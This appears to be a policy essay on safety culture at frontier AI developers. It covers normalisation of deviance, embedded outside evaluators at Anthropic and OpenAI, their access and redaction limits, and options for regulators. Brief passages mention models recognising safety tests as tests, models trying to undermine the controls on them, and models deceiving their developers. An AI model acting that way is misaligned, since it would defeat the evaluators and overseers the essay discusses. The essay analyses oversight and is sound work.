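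AI researchers are in demand, and one who dislikes how their employer handles risk can usually find another job. So Willmott's argument that people hide their values because they depend on their wages applies less to them than to a miner in a remote town. But when these researchers resign, the company loses critics, and repeated resignations could leave its staff more united and its work less safe.

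People learn to evaluate frontier models largely by building them. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that this expertise accumulates within AI developers, and that the gap between what developers and outsiders can assess grows every year. Hopkins thought the United States lacked inspectors who could match the best minds in the oil industry, where the technology changes much more slowly than in AI.

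It is hard to tell whether any policy on culture works at AI firms, because they have had too few serious incidents, such as the Hugging Face hack, for anyone to compare them. INPO could count emergency shutdowns, and researchers could count infections and injuries. Hopkins's advice to study well kicks suggests that collecting near misses would partly help. AI firms may find this easier than drillers do, because they can keep transcripts of what a model did and can often rerun the same test.

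The most awkward difference may be how quickly AI develops. Norway took about nine years to correct its culture clause, and Wells Fargo took more than seven to satisfy the Federal Reserve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, judged in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If a regulator needs a decade to learn how to influence a developer's culture, it may be too late.

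### What developers built for themselves

The argument for letting developers build their own safety culture begins with the safety work they already do. They test their models for dangerous abilities, pay people to find flaws by attacking the models, and publish policies that call for stronger safeguards as models become more capable. They adopted much of this before any law required it. Barkett and colleagues, who favour outside oversight, grant that people in AI safety are far more aware of the risks than NASA, the NRC or Boeing were at a comparable stage.

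An early rule could also do harm. Suppose a regulator had ordered every developer to use the best safety test of 2024. Companies would still have to run it on models that can recognise it as a test, and their staff would learn that safety means completing an exercise they know is useless.

But a company can withdraw its own commitments. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped the promise. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and cited the decision among its reasons. The statement accused the company of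 warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

Anthropic's reasoning may well be correct, since a pause by one company wouldn't stop the others. But a promise to pause is needed only when pausing would hurt the company, and competitors will nearly always be pressing ahead then. If no company can keep such a promise alone, that is a strong argument for a regulator that can hold all of them to it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to accept part of this argument, since he called in September for the whole industry to slow down.

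### How a firm can comply and still drift

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger and called the process she found the normalisation of deviance. People depart from a safety standard, no disaster follows, and after enough repetitions the departure seems normal. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, but the erosion looked more acceptable each time a shuttle came home safely. On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that freezing weather could make the seals fail. By then they were expected to prove that the launch was unsafe, though NASA should have carried the burden of proving it safe. Managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died.

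Barkett and colleagues find the same pattern at Three Mile Island and in Boeing's 737 MAX, and name four causes. Pressure to produce makes safety work look like an obstacle. Past success is mistaken for evidence of safety. Warnings don't get from one department to another, and overseers grow too friendly with the people they oversee. They argue that all four are present in AI companies, and that a company can complete every safety process it has and still drift towards disaster.

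Suppose a developer's policy requires a week of testing before each release. One release is running late, so the team tests for three days and writes down why that is enough. Nothing goes wrong. The next team cites the precedent, and a year later the developer changes the policy to three days. Every team has followed the procedure or recorded its reasons for an exception, so an auditor who compares the records with the policy will find no violations.

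This differs from symbolic compliance. The Australian miners who filled in a week's worth of hazard cards at home knew the cards meant nothing, whereas the engineers in this example believe in their tests. A regulator would catch the miners by asking whether staff follow the safety policy, but would have to compare this year's policy with last year's to catch the engineers.

Barkett and colleagues explain how drift could happen much better than they show that it has happened. Their three cases all ended in disaster, and they don't discuss companies that drifted and recovered, or never drifted. They admit that their cases can't show how often drift leads to failure. They treat the resignations of safety researchers and the repeated rewriting of safety policies as signs of drift, but admit that both would equally fit companies that were learning.

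They do suggest a way to tell learning from drift. A company that is learning should change its policies when it discovers something about safety, while one that is drifting should change them in response to competitors. Anthropic's decision in February counts towards drift on this test, because the company gave competition as its reason. But it is one revision, and Anthropic announced it openly, unlike the slow, unnoticed change Vaughan described. A later revision, in April, went the other way by giving Anthropic's independent governance body a bigger role in outside reviews, according to the newsletter Signal and Syntax. To apply the test properly, someone would have to code every revision at every developer.

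Barkett and colleagues want change to be forced from outside, but they don't think more rules will be enough, because drift happens among people who follow rules. They would give safety staff the power to stop a release, and the managers who want to ship it couldn't overrule them. Each new model would need its own evidence of safety, whatever happened with the last one. If an engineer objected to a release, someone would have to answer in writing and pass the objection to people outside the product's chain of command.

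### Principles first, rules later

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, propose a compromise between trusting developers and giving them orders. Lawmakers would begin with broad principles, such as that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure, perhaps with a few specific rules, and add more rules as they learn more. Meanwhile, regulators and outside experts would closely monitor how developers apply the principles, and governments would urgently hire people who can do this.

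Schuett and colleagues state seven assumptions behind their proposal. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices but have incentives that don't match the public interest. They also assume that regulators lack expertise and information but can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that developers can cope with not knowing exactly what the law requires. They accept that anyone who rejects these assumptions might reasonably want more rules sooner.

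Most of the assumptions still look sound, and experience in other industries supports the general approach, but supervision is the weak point. The Dutch central bank could work from broad expectations because it had psychologists to send into boardrooms. Norway's petroleum regulator began with a broad clause and no agreed way to check compliance, and companies responded with T-shirts and surveys. The EU's AI Office still has few staff. If governments adopt the principles before they hire the experts, firms will in effect regulate themselves at first.

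Drift could also spoil the second stage. Regulators who write rules after a few years of principles will look at what developers do. If developers have slowly cut a week of testing to three days, the new rule may well require only three days.

### A thousand signatures

In July 2026 about a thousand workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies petitioned the US government to regulate AI, as Washenko (2026) reported in *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*. This call for outside pressure came from inside the companies, although the debate usually treats outside pressure and values that grow within as opposites.

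They had a practical reason to do so. An engineer who persuades one employer to spend another month on testing may only be helping a competitor, but a law would delay every company equally. It would also strengthen safety staff in arguments with their managers, as outside requirements did at Norwegian shipping companies and in some English intensive care units. If many people at AI companies want that kind of help, regulation can build on existing support inside those companies.

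The petition suggests that a regulator's first task at these companies may be to protect and strengthen values that some staff already hold. It can't show how many staff hold them, because the signers chose to sign and Google and Meta alone employ far more than a thousand people. Signing an open letter about an industry also doesn't mean that someone would tell their own manager that next week's release is unsafe.

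### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors some regulators place in banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same kind of access that month. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such evaluators could watch a model being developed, follow the decisions about releasing it, talk directly to employees, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. They would learn a good deal about the company's culture, even if their job was to test models.

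#### Access

Anthropic started in October with six people from METR. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the six have employee-like access and will publish the results of their risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company also gave them equipment and a place to work.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and will study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*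 adds that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

The limits on talking to staff matter most for culture. OpenAI has approved a list of employees who may speak to Apollo. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, OpenAI must be told before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who fears a manager is unlikely to come forward on those terms. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages either.

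Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and concludes that OpenAI chose good evaluators without being forced to, but fell short of Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called that promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

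#### Redaction

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can suppress a report simply because it is unfavourable. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes, and Apollo's terms forbid redacting a finding just because it looks bad. But both companies can remove confidential information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

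Four companies gave METR access to their best internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR reported that, with noted exceptions, the redactions didn't affect its conclusions. In its November assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing, METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. That is a respectable reason, but it means outsiders may see the least evidence where the risk and the commercial value are both greatest.

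The evaluators have still found things that the public would otherwise have missed. In a section of its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) published a review of that section in May, agreeing with the conclusion but finding the evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a staff survey that was too small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

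A later case is more informative about culture. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR was able to read and which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the indicators implied 1.97, and thought "about two" would have been a more informative description.

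The public sentence was narrowly accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but readers would have imagined a smaller number than the company had in mind. The private report is a mildly encouraging sign about Anthropic's culture, because someone there was willing to write down an uncomfortable possibility. The public version is less encouraging, and an outsider could have noticed the difference only by reading both.

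#### Who can end it

A bank can't dismiss its supervisors, but both AI companies let their evaluators in voluntarily. They have signed a White House accord pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators, though such a pledge leaves them much freedom over whom to admit and on what terms. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce end after a few months unless the parties agree to continue, as Transluce and OpenAI intend to do in 2027.

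An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. That committee is a better audience than the managers who run the tests, but it belongs to the same organisation. The outside engineers at Peach Bottom could go to the NRC when managers ignored them, and an AI evaluator also needs a body outside the organisation to go to.

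#### Capture

Evaluators can also come to see things as the company does. METR is funded by donations, though AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works alongside some of them in a shared research centre. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR's reviews of Anthropic don't read like the work of a captured evaluator, but it has not yet had to publish a finding that might make Anthropic lose a major product.

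The ties are closer in two other cases. Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate its models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture is also the biggest corporate user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic said that the money should come from a shared fund or from government, but that neither source exists yet. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

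A regulator could remove several of these problems. It could choose the evaluators, pay them from a levy on all developers, and give them a legal right to enter company premises and speak to any employee in private. Companies could still remove trade secrets from the public report, but the regulator would receive the full version in confidence. The evaluators would still have friends in the industry, so the regulator should also rotate them.

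### Six options for a regulator

Embedded evaluators are one of several tools, each with some relevant evidence from another industry. That evidence is mostly indirect, because nobody has tested any of these tools on AI developers and measured the effect on their culture.

| Option | How it might work | Nearest evidence | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff protections | Staff who report a danger have less to fear | Workers reported less at Australian mines where they feared punishment | The firm finds another reason to dismiss them |
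| Named responsibility | An executive can't claim ignorance when a warning goes unanswered | British banks improved their controls, with unclear effects on culture | Executives collect paperwork to protect themselves |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders see decisions as people make them | METR found faults in Anthropic's reports | The firm controls access, or evaluators grow too close to it |
| Culture assessments | Directors have to discuss how they handle bad news | Dutch boards generally accepted them, but their effect is unproven | Frightened staff stay silent and directors perform |
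| Incident reporting | Firms learn from near misses before a disaster | Air traffic controllers study every case of planes coming too close | Firms report less if every report brings trouble |
| Fixed rules | Every competitor bears the same cost | Random inspections reduced injuries in California | The rule goes out of date and the check becomes a ritual |

Several of these options depend on one another. An executive who is personally responsible for safety has reason to want bad news early, but also to avoid having it in writing. Protecting staff who report problems helps, because an executive who ignores a warning then has to worry that the engineer who raised it will go to the authorities. Without that protection, making executives personally responsible could discourage people from raising concerns.

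The threat of punishment can discourage people from reporting incidents. Barkett and colleagues want AI companies to copy aviation's no-fault system, in which people can report a mistake so that others learn from it. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents in the summer of 2026 and then received formal demands from the European Commission. The Commission could hardly ignore a hacked company, but its response may make other developers less willing to disclose. One solution is to keep two channels, with no penalty for reporting a near miss and a heavy one for hiding serious harm. The boundary between them would need to be clear enough for an engineer to apply under pressure.

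Some fixed rules for AI firms don't depend on the technology, so the usual objection that AI changes too fast for such rules doesn't apply to them. A regulator could require every developer to answer written safety objections before release and keep a record of both the objections and the answers. It could also require developers to publish each change to their safety policy with the reason for it, which would make drift much easier to see. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A rule could allow this delay for a security flaw, which attackers might exploit, but not for a finding that managers had ignored a warning.

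The options also require very different skills. Few people outside the companies have the expertise to judge whether a model would deceive its developers. Finding out whether anyone answered an engineer's objection, and whether the engineer still works there, takes legal powers and some persistence, and regulators already have people who can do it.
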